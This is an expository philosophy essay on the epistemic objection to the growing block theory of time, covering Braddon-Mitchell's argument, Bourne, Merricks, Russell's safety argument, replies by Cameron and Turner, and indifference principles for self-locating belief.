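# "How do we know it is now now?": the epistemic objection to the growing block theory of time

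## The growing block theory and Braddon-Mitchell's argument

The epistemic objection is an argument against the growing block theory of time, which holds that past and present things exist, future things do not, and reality grows as time passes, so that the present is the latest edge of what exists. David Braddon-Mitchell presented the argument in a five-page paper, "How Do We Know It Is Now Now?", published in the journal *Analysis* in 2004. He argued that if the theory is true, past people still exist and wrongly believe that they are at the edge, and none of us can know that we are not among them. The first reply appeared the same year, and philosophers now treat the argument as the standard objection to the theory.

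### What exists, on four theories

In 49 BC Julius Caesar led an army across the Rubicon, a river in northern Italy. Everyone agrees that this happened, but philosophers disagree about whether the crossing exists. In everyday English "the crossing exists" means that it exists now, which is false on every theory. Philosophers of time often use "exists" without tense. *What Is It Like to Be Past?*, a defence of the growing block theory, gives the example of "2 is even", where "is" has no tense. In this sense, the crossing exists if a full inventory of reality would include it.

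Presentists answer no, because they hold that only present things exist. On their view, the crossing happened but no longer exists, and Caesar is no more real than a character in a novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that only present things would exist at the first moment of a growing block too, so a presentist has to hold that it is *always* the case that only present things exist.

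Eternalists answer yes. On their view, past, present and future things all exist equally, and no time is objectively special. The crossing exists some two thousand years before now, and whatever happens on the banks of the Rubicon in the year 3000 exists too. On the moving spotlight theory, all these things also exist, but one time is objectively present, and which time that is changes. The crossing therefore exists but is no longer present. Broad (1923), in *Scientific Thought*, compared the idea to the spot from a policeman's lantern moving along the fronts of the houses in a street.

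On the growing block theory, the crossing and this morning both exist, but nothing exists in the year 3000, or even next week. A slice is everything located at one moment. The block grows as new slices come into existence, and the last slice is the present.

The argument involves two notions of the present. The indexical present is the time at which a thought or utterance occurs, as "here" picks out the speaker's place. Caesar's indexical present is a moment in 49 BC. The objective present is the one time that is present in itself. Eternalists recognise only the indexical present. Presentists also recognise an objective one, but since they believe that only one time exists, the two must coincide. Growing block theorists recognise both, and on their view the two differ for nearly all the thoughts in the block, because those thoughts occur earlier than its edge.

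### Broad's growing world

Broad brought up the policeman's lantern to reject it. When presentness lights up an event, the lighting-up is itself an event, so it ought to belong to the series of events rather than happen to the series from outside. Saying that the light moves from event A to event B only means that B has presentness when A is past, which is what the image was meant to explain.

Broad's alternative compares an event becoming past to a youngest son ceasing to be the youngest. Tom Smith is the youngest son of John Smith until John has another boy. Tom himself need not change, but there is now a brother for him to be older than. Similarly, a present event has nothing after it, and it becomes past when "fresh slices of existence" are added. Broad's example is Queen Anne's death. When it happened, it came into relations with everything that already existed, and it keeps those relations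 for ever. When Lord Bolingbroke later heard the news and swore, the death gained a new relation, that of having caused an oath. According to Broad, gaining relations of this kind is all that ever happens to an event once it exists.

It follows that nothing ever stops being real. On Broad's account, when we say that something has ceased to exist, we mean only that it has ceased to be present. The future, by contrast, is not yet real. If someone judges today that tomorrow will be wet, there is not yet any fact to make the judgment true or false, so it is neither. It becomes one or the other when tomorrow comes, and stays that way.

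Deng, in *Making sense of the growing block view*, calls the theory highly plausible to intuition. It has an open future, a real passage of time, and a past solid enough to talk about. "Socrates was a philosopher" is true, and the growing block theorist can identify Socrates as its truthmaker, the thing that makes it true. Presentists, who deny that Socrates exists, cannot do this, and have resorted to what Heathwood (2005), in *The real price of the dead past*, describes as "semantic and metaphysical gymnastics". Broad also gave a less often repeated argument that we remember some past events directly, but nobody has the same direct acquaintance with future ones. That difference would be odd if the future existed and merely lay in the other direction, but if the future is nothing, there is nothing there to be acquainted with.

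### The argument

The trouble comes from the feature that supplies the truthmakers. Caesar is not a record or a trace of a man. He is a man, wet to the knees and thinking. Braddon-Mitchell's argument, whose key passages Russell (2015) quotes in *Temporary Safety Hazards*, goes like this:

1. Caesar exists, some two thousand years back from the edge. He is crossing the Rubicon and believes that he is doing so in the objective present.
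2. Caesar is wrong. He was right once, when his slice was the last, but many more slices have come into existence since.
3. Nothing in our experience separates our case from his. To know that our slice is the last, we would need to know that no stretch of reality lies beyond it, and we have no independent access to that.
4. So we do not know that we are in the objective present.
5. Indeed, our slice might be the last, or there might be a day of reality beyond it, or a thousand years, or any other amount. By an indifference principle (a rule that tells a thinker to spread credence equally over possibilities that nothing in the evidence separates) these are all equally likely. Only one of them puts us at the edge. So we are almost certainly in the past.

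In Heathwood's example, for all we know, the edge of the block is in the thirty-seventh millennium and we are in the distant past. Braddon-Mitchell concludes that the growing block theory must be false, because it allows doubt about whether we are present, and such doubt is absurd. Heathwood reports having found the theory attractive until reading Braddon-Mitchell's paper.

Miller, in *The New Growing Block Theory vs Presentism*, explains the paper's title by taking the first "now" in "it is now now" as indexical and the second as objective. Nobody can be wrong about the indexical "now". Caesar is right when he thinks "this is when I am", and always will be, but he is wrong to believe that this time is also the edge of the block.

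Broad's account of becoming past supports the third step. If an event that becomes past only gains relations to later events, then Caesar's thoughts and sensations in 49 BC, including the feeling of cold water, are exactly as they were when 49 BC was the edge. A growing block theorist who rejects this step has to give up part of Broad's account, as Forrest did by proposing that past people exist but are no longer conscious.

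Step 5 is a stronger conclusion than step 4. Russell notes that any argument for the low probability is also an argument for ignorance, since nobody knows something that is extremely unlikely from their own perspective. But one could fail to know that one is at the edge without its being *unlikely* that one is there, much as someone with a good forgery detector might not know that a particular painting is genuine. Step 5 also depends on the indifference principle, and it is disputed whether equal credence is the right response here. Step 4 doesn't need the principle, but it does need some other justification for moving from "it would feel the same" to "you don't know", and Russell complains that Braddon-Mitchell never gave one.

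### Who escapes

Braddon-Mitchell thought that the objection does not threaten presentism. If only the present exists, then knowing that we exist is enough to guarantee that we are present, because there is no past Caesar who shares our evidence and is wrong. Some philosophers doubt that this guarantee is worth much, since one would first have to know that presentism is true. Eternalists avoid the objection by denying that there is an objective present. Caesar therefore can't be mistaken about whether he is in it, and his belief that he exists now is true in the only sense of "now" that eternalists accept.

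The objection also applies to the moving spotlight theory, if anything more strongly, because future people as well as past ones would wrongly believe they are present. In general, it threatens any theory that combines many real times with one privileged time. One such theory is Storrs McCall's branching theory, on which many possible futures exist as branches and all but one drop away as the present reaches them. Bourne (2002), in *When am I?*, pointed out that on this theory we might be future people living on one of the branches, and a decision made by someone in what we think of as history could make us vanish.

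### Bourne and Lewis

Bourne's paper came out two years before Braddon-Mitchell's and makes much the same argument, under the name "the Present Problem". Heathwood acknowledges that Bourne's came first, and says that Forrest had already noticed this. Bourne mostly uses Plato in place of Caesar, but the sharpest version of the argument is about someone who believes the growing block theory today and believed it yesterday. Yesterday this person went over the arguments and concluded that their time was the objective present. Yesterday's thinker is as real as today's and just as convinced. Today's thinker knows that yesterday's is mistaken, "so how do I know that I now am not?" It is hard to reply that today's thinker is better placed to know, because yesterday's is the same person, with the same education and the same reasons.

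One might object that Plato made no mistake, because his belief was true when he held it and a belief need only meet that standard. Bourne replies that a presentist can say this but a growing block theorist can't. For the presentist, Plato had a true belief, and neither he nor the belief exists any longer. For the growing block theorist, there exists a past time at which Plato still believes, falsely, that his time is the objective present. Bourne compares treating Plato as real but his belief as merely past to having had one's cake while still eating it. This reply is the most contestable move in the paper, because it assumes that a growing block theorist must describe the past without tense. Button (2006) rejects that assumption in *There's no time like the Present*.

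Bourne modelled his argument on one about possible worlds in David Lewis's *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours and that "actual" just means "in this world". Some philosophers held that one world is actual in an absolute sense, and that we know it is ours because we are directly acquainted with our own actuality. Lewis replied by imagining an elder sister he never had. She would have had the same acquaintance, so in some other world she is fooled by the same evidence that is meant to give us knowledge. Replacing the sister with Plato and absolute actuality with the objective present gives the Present Problem. Forrest, in *The Napoleon Delusion Argument*, credits Lewis with the argument about time as well. In Forrest's version, Napoleon is thinking about what is going on "now", in 1815, and we pity his delusion. But the growing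 block theorist has no grounds for denying that the edge has already reached 2115, and that we are dead people who think it is 2014.

A growing block theorist could accept that we are probably past, just as we have accepted other surprises about time from physics. Bourne considers this response and thinks it undercuts the reasons for holding the theory. Many people adopt the theory because time seems to pass. But past people have the same experience of passage with plenty of reality ahead of them, so the absence of a future cannot explain the experience. Michael Tooley, the growing block theorist who was Bourne's main target, argued from the nature of causation and claimed no support from experience. Bourne replies that past people's causal interactions are also the same as ours.

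### Merricks's dilemma

In *Good-Bye Growing Block*, Merricks (2006) turned that worry about motivation into a dilemma. His example is Nero, who is sitting in the Colosseum thinking "I am sitting here at the present time". The ordinary word "present" means either the edge of reality or the indexical present.

If "the present" means the edge of the block, then Nero's thought is false, and so, almost certainly, is anyone's thought that they are reading at the present time. Each such thought is at the edge for an instant and behind it ever after. Merricks adds in a footnote that if the edge has no thickness and thinking takes time, no thought about the present is ever at the edge.

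Merricks regards this reading as uncharitable and recommends the other. If "present" ordinarily means the indexical present, Nero is right that he is present, as are we, and the scepticism goes away. But "future" must then mean what comes after the indexical present, and the growing block theory leaves open whether that exists. "My death is in the future" is true in this sense when I say it, yet my death may already be in the block, like Nero's. The same is true of tomorrow's weather. Broad took it as obvious that there is no such fact as the wetness of tomorrow, but on this reading he was entitled to say only that there are no facts beyond the edge of the block, wherever that edge may be. Merricks concludes that the theory seems natural only to people who conflate the two senses of "present".

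A comparison drives the point home. Merricks invents the growing hunk theory, on which the past, the present and exactly the next ten years exist. The objective present therefore trails the edge by ten years. The theory sounds silly, and nothing recommends it. Yet it is hard to say what its believer and the growing block theorist disagree about. Both accept that reality has a growing edge, and that there is a slice ten years behind it. They differ over which slice gets the label "objective present", and Merricks takes that to be a difference about words. (If time had a beginning there could be a real difference, since a growing hunk would presumably start out with ten years already in it.)

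The growing block theorist will want to reply that this is more than a label, because the edge is the present we have all known since childhood. Merricks allows that this reply would separate the two theories. But it also brings back the first reading of "present", on which we are almost certainly wrong about what is present. Tomorrow would then probably be past, as would one's own death and any settlements on Mars in the fourth millennium.

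The second horn damages the theory less than Merricks suggests, though perhaps enough to undermine it. Wherever we are in the block, everything earlier than us exists, so statements about our past still have truthmakers. But we can no longer be sure that our own future is open, and without that assurance, someone who wants a real past could as well be an eternalist. The first horn relies on the claim that we are almost certainly mistaken in believing we are present, which is the fifth step of Braddon-Mitchell's argument. A growing block theorist with a good answer to that step could let "present" mean the edge, count Nero as mistaken, and ignore the growing hunk.

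## Evidence, safety and the danger of false belief

Braddon-Mitchell still needs a premise about what knowledge requires before he can infer our own ignorance from Caesar's undetectable mistake. Russell tries several and finds that the most obvious one would rule out nearly all our knowledge, not just our knowledge of the time. The one he settles on doesn't depend on how many past people there are or how their experience feels.

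### The brain in a vat

The simplest candidate is a premise Russell calls Experience: if what your experience is like is compatible with P being false, then you do not know P.

Russell's example is Grover, a growing block theorist who believes that a particular time, say noon today, is objectively present. Grover's experience is compatible with noon already being past, so by Experience he doesn't know that it is present. But his experience is also compatible with his being a brain in a vat to which a computer feeds the sensations of an ordinary life, so by the same premise he doesn't know that he has hands. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know that they are not such a brain. If nobody can, then ignorance of the time is a small part of a much bigger problem that presentists and eternalists also have. If somebody can, Experience is false. Either way, the premise gives us no particular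 reason to reject the growing block theory.

One common reply to the sceptic is that evidence includes more than how things seem. Grover feels his hands, while Bryn, his handless counterpart in the vat, only seems to feel hands. On this view they have different evidence, although Bryn can't tell. A growing block theorist can reply similarly about time. Perhaps Grover recognises at noon, by perception or intuition, that noon is present, and nobody can recognise this about a time that is past. He would then lose this evidence without noticing when the block grows. An opponent would have to show that past and present thinkers have the same evidence, and showing that their experiences feel the same isn't enough.

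*What Is It Like to Be Past?* develops this move into a theory. When Grover has a headache, the headache has the property of presentness, and he is directly acquainted with the fact that it does. Acquaintance with the fact that makes a belief true justifies the belief and guarantees its truth. The number of mistaken past people then gives Grover no reason to doubt that his headache is present, just as the fact that the vast majority of people are not my wife gives me no reason to doubt that the woman I am looking at is. The theory covers only experiences, because someone who takes a star's shining to be present may be wrong by millions of years. Caesar still has his sensations, but he is no longer acquainted with their presentness, so they appear different from ours. The paper's short answer to how a past pain feels different from a present one is "I don't know."

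That candour is reasonable, but the theory fits poorly with Broad's version of the growing block. For Broad, a headache is present if nothing comes after it. It is hard to see how having a headache today could acquaint anyone with the absence of tomorrow. The theory seems to need presentness to be a further quality that experiences have at first and then lose, but many people find no such quality in their experience. The paper concedes that there is little prospect of progress with them.

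Another candidate premise, about disagreement, is that you do not know P if your epistemic peers (people as well placed as you are to judge) believe that P is false. Derek Lam, in *Being Pessimistic about the Objective Present*, gives the example of friends who each glance at a restaurant bill. One thinks that everybody owes $22, and all the others think $26. The first friend doesn't know that everybody owes $22, even if that is correct. Caesar, who thinks that a moment in 49 BC is present, disagrees with Grover in much the same way. But the friends have all seen the same bill. If Grover has evidence that Caesar lacks, Caesar is not his peer, so we still need an argument that their evidence is the same.

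Russell thinks that when disagreement undermines a belief, it does so by showing how easily one could have made the same mistake. That danger can exist even if nobody else is there to disagree.

### The safety argument

Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is. The belief is true, but looking ten minutes later would have produced a false one. A popular explanation is that knowledge requires safety, meaning that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. In Russell's version, if you know P, then necessarily, if anyone *closely* believes P, P is true.

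A belief is close to yours if it has a sufficiently similar basis. The basis includes what is in the believer's head, but also the environment, the causal laws and even the underlying metaphysics. A brain in a vat that believes it has hands is in such a different situation that its mistake doesn't make our own belief unsafe. So Safety, unlike Experience, doesn't rule out ordinary knowledge. Russell doesn't say exactly how similar the bases must be, and suspects that nobody can without relying on the idea of knowledge. But we can still make good judgments in many cases.

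Now let P be the proposition that noon today is objectively present. Grover believes P at noon, when it is true, and "closely" means close to Grover's belief as it is then. With the steps slightly reordered, the argument is:

1. If Grover knows P, then necessarily, if anyone closely believes P, P is true.
2. Whatever is necessarily so will always be so.
3. So if Grover knows P, it will always be so that if anyone closely believes P, P is true.
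4. Grover closely believes P.
5. If someone closely believes P, it will always be so that someone closely believes P.
6. P will not always be true.
7. So there will be a time when someone closely believes P and P is false.
8. So Grover does not know P.

Step 1 is the safety condition. One of Cameron's replies to the argument depends on step 4, although that step looks trivial because it requires only that Grover's belief be close to itself. Step 6 is true because the block grows.

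Step 2 amounts to the principle that what will happen can happen, which some logicians reject. In David Kaplan's logic, a sentence like "Obama is not actually president", considered during Obama's presidency, will one day be true but could not have been true. Russell sides with Kaplan's critics. If Kaplan is right, Russell would change "necessarily" in the safety condition to "necessarily, always", a change he thinks makes little difference.

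The argument needs only one close mistake, so it doesn't depend on how many believers are mistaken. Even if Grover were the first person ever to think about the objective present, his own belief would soon be mistaken. The argument also applies to anything else he believes that won't always be true. If he believes that it is raining, then on Broad's picture he will still believe it, back in that slice, after the rain has stopped. A growing block theorist who accepts the argument therefore risks losing knowledge of the weather as well as of the time.

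### Why the belief persists

Step 5 is where the growing block theory does its damage. Russell derives it from two claims, which I give here with ∃x for "there is something, x, such that":

- **Past things still exist.** If it was once the case that something was F, then there is something that was once F. In symbols: Always (Was ∃x Fx → ∃x Was Fx).
- **Past believings are still believings.** If there is something that once closely believed P, then there is something that closely believes P. With B for "closely believes P": Always (∃x Was Bx → ∃x Bx).

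The example of dinosaurs shows why we need both claims. There used to be dinosaurs, so by the first claim there are things that used to be dinosaurs. The first claim leaves open whether those things are still dinosaurs, large and roaring. On Broad's account of becoming past, they still are.

Grover closely believes P at noon, and whatever is so will always have been so, so at every later time it is true that someone once closely believed P. By the first claim, at every later time there is someone who once closely believed P. By the second, there is someone who closely believes P.

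A growing block theorist can't say that *every* feature survives in this way. For example, a dinosaur that was the tallest so far stopped being the tallest when a taller one came along. Believing could be like that if the basis of a belief depended on what happens later. Some philosophers hold that the causal laws depend on the whole pattern of events. If so, the laws might change as the block grows, and the bases of old beliefs might change with them. Russell calls this combination of views exotic.

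Presentists reject the first claim. On their view, nobody will believe tomorrow that noon today is present, at least not on anything like Grover's basis. Someone might trick Grover into believing it, but a belief that comes from a trick isn't close to his ordinary one.

Meghan Sullivan accepts the first claim and rejects the second. On her view everything that ever exists always exists, but things change drastically. What used to be a dinosaur is still something, but it is no longer a dinosaur and no longer takes up space. Likewise, Grover will always be something, but he won't always believe P. A growing block theorist could say the same about past people. Peter Forrest also denies that past people go on believing, as do Fabrice Correia and Sven Rosenkranz in a different way, so they too can reject step 5.

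### Are presentists any better off?

Ross Cameron, who defends a version of the moving spotlight theory, thinks that the objection gives presentists no advantage. In *From A-Theory to Presentism?* (2015), he argues that presentists can infer that they are present from the fact that they exist only if they know that presentism is true. Presumably they know this because presentism is the best theory overall. But every sensible theory with an objective present includes the claim that this time is the present. If choosing the best theory can give presentists the knowledge that they are present, it can give moving spotlight theorists and growing block theorists that knowledge too.

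Russell agrees that the presentist's reasoning is no help, but thinks that it answers the wrong question. The epistemic objection is an argument that we don't know which time is present, by theory choice or any other method, not a request to explain *how* we know. Sometimes the best answer to "How do you know?" is "I just know", and people who are wrong can say that too. Presentists reject step 5 of the argument, a premise that Broad's followers accept.

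Cameron also compares past people to brains in vats. Imagining many of them makes the doubt vivid, but whether they exist is irrelevant to whether we know. Russell agrees, since the argument works even if Grover is the first to think about the matter. The argument depends on whether there *could* be a close mistake. The growing block theory implies that there could, because there will be one, whereas presentists have no reason to think so. Kristie Miller's version of the objection also raises a problem only for non-presentists, and Lam notes that it does not need any radically sceptical principle about justification.

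Lam rejects Cameron's argument because in the restaurant example it matters that the others really do think the answer is $26. But Lam agrees with Cameron that presentists face a problem, and offers a new argument. Lam's grandfather once believed that 1967 was the present year. That belief is now false, and a presentist can say so, just as they can say that Napoleon is dead. Nearly all beliefs people have ever had about which time is present are now false, so by induction ours is too. Lam thinks this conclusion is absurd and blames it on the idea of an objective present.

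One could object that those beliefs were all true when people held them, so we can infer that ours is true too. Lam replies that how things are outweighs how they were. If oranges used to be sweet but these days are mostly sour, you should expect your next one to be sour.

I think the orange example counts against Lam. The sour oranges are ones people eat these days, like the one you are about to eat. For a presentist, the false beliefs in Lam's sample differ from ours because nobody holds them any more. Lam considers a similar objection, that we can't infer that a friend is dead because most people are, and answers that we can see the friend, whereas nothing separates our belief from the grandfather's. But a presentist can separate them, because the grandfather no longer holds his. Only someone who thinks that past people still hold their beliefs has to give up this answer, so the induction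 seems to depend on what exists after all.

### Which beliefs are close?

Cameron's other defence accepts the safety condition and disputes which beliefs count as close. We judge whether Caesar's horse could easily have slipped in the river by imagining situations in which the crossing is happening in the objective present, not ones in which it is two thousand years in the past. Cameron thinks we should treat beliefs the same way, so I should judge whether my belief that I am present could easily have been false by considering only situations in which I hold it in the objective present. The belief is true in all of those situations, so it is safe.

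Russell replies by applying Cameron's rule to Caesar. Caesar's belief is false, and he holds it in the objective past. Under the rule, the only beliefs close to it are those people hold in the objective present, and all of those are true. Caesar's belief is therefore safe, despite being false. It isn't even close to itself, which is what step 4 requires of Grover's belief.

Cameron could patch the rule by adding that every belief, as it currently stands, is close to itself. Caesar's belief would then be unsafe, and Grover's would still be safe at noon. Russell would then have to rely on his other complaint. When the edge moves on, Grover's belief keeps its situation, causal role and feel, yet on Cameron's account it stops being relevantly similar to what it was a moment before. Russell finds this very strange, and so do I, but he admits that it is a matter of judgment and doesn't expect Cameron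 to concede.

He also guesses that Cameron's proposal sounds right because "when" is ambiguous. In one sense, Caesar crosses the Rubicon in 49 BC, because that is where the crossing lies in the block. In another sense, he crosses it at every time since, because at each of those times reality still includes him crossing. Caesar's belief was true "when he held it" only in the first sense.

Deasy and Tallant (2020), in *Hazardous Conditions Persist*, assessed five versions of the epistemic objection and found that only Russell's avoids implausible principles that lead to radical scepticism. Miller sets out one of the rejected versions in *Times, Locations, and the Epistemic Objection*. Its premises are that knowledge requires good evidence and that we can't have good evidence that no time is later than ours, because past people are in a subjectively indistinguishable situation. This version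 fails for the same reason as Experience. Deasy and Tallant also objected to the main replies to the safety argument, and concluded that the argument still threatens theories that combine an objective present with other real times.

One could still attack the safety condition itself. In *Safety and Future Dependence*, Zhao (2025) argues that either some unsafe beliefs are knowledge, or the condition implausibly implies that whether you know something now may depend on the future. Russell's argument looks open to this complaint, since the trouble with Grover's belief at noon is what happens to it afterwards. But a growing block theorist who gives up safety needs another explanation of what is wrong with telling the time by a stopped clock.

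### Eternalists who believe that it is now noon

Eternalists were supposed to escape the objection. Russell argues that many of them don't, because of what they think beliefs are about.

The philosopher John Perry described a professor who believes all morning that a department meeting starts at noon, but doesn't get up until noon. At that point the professor seems to acquire a new belief, that the meeting starts *now*. Many eternalists explain this by saying that what we believe can be a property of times. At noon the professor comes to believe the property of being the time at which the meeting starts. What the professor believes is true at noon and false at eleven, because only noon has this property.

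Russell argues that these eternalists should accept every step of the safety argument. Caesar believes the property of being a certain moment in 49 BC. Our time lacks that property, so Caesar believes something that is not true. Eternalists think his believing is as genuine as ours. If the argument refutes the moving spotlight theory, it also refutes this kind of eternalism, and the professor doesn't *know* that the meeting is starting. Russell advises giving up objects of belief that change in truth value. The professor's case resembles that of someone who believes that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is, though both are Venus, and the same treatment should work for both cases.

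Turner (2018), in *Safely Believing in B-Time*, replies on behalf of these eternalists with a parody. Suppose Turner is sitting and believes that he is, while his colleague Ford is standing. On the kind of view at issue, what Turner believes is the property of sitting. Ford could reason, "Turner believes sitting, sitting isn't true of me, so Turner is wrong." That would be bizarre, because Turner's belief is wrong only if Turner isn't sitting. In the same way, a belief about what time it is now is wrong only if the time at which someone holds it lacks the property believed. Caesar's time has the property he believes it to have, so he has made no mistake, and our own beliefs are in no danger of a similar one.

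Russell had anticipated something like this. He asked why a moving spotlight theorist couldn't say the same, and objected that saying so lets a belief be both safe and false. Turner answers that for an eternalist "false" here means only that *our* time lacks the property, and that this is no more a defect in Caesar's belief than Ford's standing is a defect in Turner's. Turner takes no position on whether the argument works against the moving spotlight theory.

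I think Turner's answer succeeds for eternalists, but a growing block theorist can't easily use it. Eternalists deny that there is a further fact about which time is present, so there is no such fact for Caesar to get wrong. Growing block theorists hold that the present is where reality ends, and they usually take our beliefs about the present to be about that. They could insist on judging Caesar's belief only by how things stood in 49 BC, but then it is less clear what role the objective present plays in our beliefs about time.

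## Probability, counting and self-locating belief

Russell's safety argument requires only one mistaken belief close to Grover's, and at most it shows that Grover doesn't know which time is present. Braddon-Mitchell and Merricks made the stronger claim that, on the growing block theory, we are almost certainly in the past. Their claim is about proportions, so it depends on what one counts.

### Slices, stages and sizes

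Philosophers have counted three different things to work out the chance that we are at the edge of the block. The counts are easy to confuse because, in a small example, each gives 1/100.

One version of the objection relies on counting. If the block has 100 slices, each with a thinker who believes they are at the edge, only one of them is right. Theodore Sider gives an argument of this kind in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). George Washington sees flowers blooming in 1776 and thinks that 1776 is present, while we see flowers blooming in 2011 and think that 2011 is. Our evidence is no better than Washington's, and only one of infinitely many times is present, so probably we are both wrong. Sider was attacking the moving spotlight theory, as the original passage, quoted in Deasy's *The moving spotlight theory* (2014), shows. Builes uses the argument against the growing block in *Look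 at the time!*.

Merricks counts the stages of the block's growth at which a single thought is true or false. My thought that I am reading at the present time is true while its slice is the last one and false ever after, so if we check it at 100 stages, it is true at one of them. Miller counts "predicaments" in the same way. A predicament is how things seem to a person on a particular slice when a particular time is objectively present, so one person on one slice has a new predicament every time the block grows.

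Braddon-Mitchell counts the possible sizes of reality. Our own slice stays fixed, and there might be anywhere from 0 to 99 slices beyond it. If these 100 hypotheses are equally likely, the chance that there are no slices beyond ours is 1/100.

The slice count has 100 thinkers, all of whom exist. The stage count has one thinker in one block at 100 points in the block's growth. The size count has 100 hypotheses, only one of which is true. A principle that justifies equal credence in one of these situations may not justify it in the others.

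### Elga's principle

Ignorance can't always call for equal credence, because that rule can assign two different credences to the same outcome. Builes gives this usual argument in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, using the example of a die. The die will either land on 1 or not, which suggests a credence of 1/2 that it will, but it has six faces, which suggests 1/6.

Elga defends a much narrower rule in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, learns that someone has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. The two have indistinguishable experiences. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

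Elga's general principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Two centred worlds are similar if they mark places in the same possible world and the marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states.

The argument for it uses a coin. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think on waking:

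1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
3. It should also be 10% if he learns that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads, *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it by imagining that the researchers keep the duplicate in a coma if the coin lands heads and Al in a coma if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up has exactly the knowledge that the third claim describes. Al went to sleep worried that the coin would land tails, and it would be absurd for him to plan to wake up relieved whatever the result.

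The second and third claims imply that heads-and-Al makes up the same share of "heads-and-Al or tails-and-Al" as of "heads-and-Al or tails-and-duplicate". The two tails possibilities must therefore have equal credence, 0.45 each. Heads-and-Al then gets 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for heads-and-duplicate, so Al's credence that he is Al is 0.5.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this reasoning is circular, because the coma case supports the third claim only if one already accepts the principle. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse uncertainty with risk. Having no idea which of two people I am doesn't mean I face something like a fair coin toss. This matters for the growing block because the objection to it relies mainly on the move from "we can't tell" to "99% likely".

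Even if the principle is right, it doesn't apply across possible worlds. Elga rejects the unrestricted version, that indistinguishable predicaments always deserve equal credence, and calls it "ABSURD-CLAIM-THAT-I-DON'T-ENDORSE". Under that version, you would have to give a world in which you are a brain in a vat as much credence as the world you think you are in.

Miller calls this absurd claim the Strong Indifference Principle, and rejects it too. Miller's Weak Indifference Principle is roughly Elga's. Miller's Weaker Indifference Principle also requires that the people be connected to their surroundings in the same way, to accommodate philosophers who think that justification depends on more than how things seem. Under this principle, a brain in a vat and a person with hands need not divide their credence equally between being one and being the other, even if they live in the same world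 and feel the same.

### What the principle licenses

Elga's principle doesn't support counting slices, because the slices are not indistinguishable. Caesar feels cold water and sees an army, and we don't. The principle would apply only if the block contained 100 perfect copies of our own situation. Sider requires only that the evidence be similar, but even then the count has a worse problem. Suppose I know from the calendar that I am in slice 40. If the block has 100 slices, the chance that I am at the edge is zero, and if it has 40, I am certainly there. The answer 1/100 is right for someone who knows the size of the block but has lost track of the date, whereas we know the date but not the size.

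The stage count does better because it follows one thought, which on Broad's view feels the same at every stage. Miller argues that the stage count also meets the extra condition of the Weaker principle. If a red chair in one slice causes a belief about it three slices later, the chair remains the cause of that belief whether the block ends at the slice containing the belief or 200 slices further on.

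It is less clear whether the stages belong to the same possible world. Builes points out that "possible world" can mean everything that exists, or everything that did, does or will exist. Suppose presentism is true, and exactly three people ever share your evidence, one at an earlier time and two at a later one. If a world includes everything that did, does or will exist, all three are in one world, and you should have a credence of 1/3 in being each of them. If it includes only what exists, no world ever contains all three, so the principle requires equal credence only between the two who exist together. Builes holds that how to apply the principle depends on one's metaphysics, and this view fits the first sense better.

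The result of the stage count depends on the same choice. If a world is everything that exists, a block of 40 slices and a block of 41 are different worlds, and Elga's principle doesn't apply across them. If a world includes everything that will exist, the stages are all in one world and the principle gives 1/100. Miller argues for including all the stages, because a theory that listed only one would describe a static block. But a growing block theorist can agree that the theory describes every stage and still hold that only one of them obtains. Someone unsure which stage obtains is then unsure how big reality is, so the stage count becomes the size count.

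Miller denies that the reasons for believing the growing block theory are also reasons for thinking that we are at its edge, because nothing in the theory singles out our slice as the last. If anything, the theory implies that any given slice is past at nearly every stage. Miller contrasts our position with that of someone who truly believes that the world contains 100 simulations of them, but whose reason for believing this also shows that they aren't one of the simulations, and who can therefore ignore the number of simulations.

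Miller also uses the stage count to argue that our belief comes from an unreliable mechanism. A mechanism that produces 100 beliefs, 99 of them false, is unreliable, and Miller sees no appreciable difference if it produces one belief that is true at one stage and false at 99. But the two cases do seem different. A machine that correctly prints "it is now 3:00" on a slip of paper is working well, even though the slip will be wrong forever afterwards.

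The size count is the hardest to justify. Realities of different sizes contain different things, so in the first sense of "world" the count needs the principle that Elga calls absurd. As with the die, the result also depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "there is something beyond us" and "there is nothing beyond us", indifference gives us a 1/2 chance of being at the edge, not 1/100.

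Braddon-Mitchell sets no upper limit on how much reality there might be beyond us, which makes the problem worse. Nobody can give the same positive credence to infinitely many rival hypotheses, because the total would exceed one. Giving each zero breaks countable additivity, a standard rule of probability, because the zeros don't add up to one. Weatherson uses a similar case, with infinitely many indistinguishable rooms, against Elga's principle. Builes would rather give up countable additivity than the principle, but also offers a version of the principle that covers only finite cases. That version doesn't help someone who wants to count infinitely many possible sizes of reality.

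### Is the evidence the same?

All three counts also share a problem. Russell points out that an indifference principle applies only to possibilities that our evidence leaves open. The probability argument therefore needs the same missing proof as the arguments from experience and disagreement, namely that Grover loses no relevant evidence when the block grows and he is no longer at its edge.

Elga's wording appears to skip this step, because it mentions only how things seem. Builes rewrites the principle to cover centred worlds in the same possible world that are "compatible with your evidence", whatever evidence turns out to be. This lets philosophers who think that seeing one's hands is better evidence than seeming to see them accept the principle, but it also means that the principle can't settle Russell's question.

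Russell mentions that the missing proof could be supplied by arguing that evidence itself must be safe. Macherla (2021) takes a similar route in *The Unknown Present*. Deasy and Tallant had rejected the indifference argument on the ground that our evidence is what we know, and someone at the edge may know that they are there. Macherla replies that the safety argument has already shown that they don't know this, so past and present believers are on a par and we should be indifferent between them. But if the safety argument works, it shows without any counting that we don't know whether we are present. Counting is then useful only for showing that we are *probably* past, and this still requires a principle that justifies using one of the counts.

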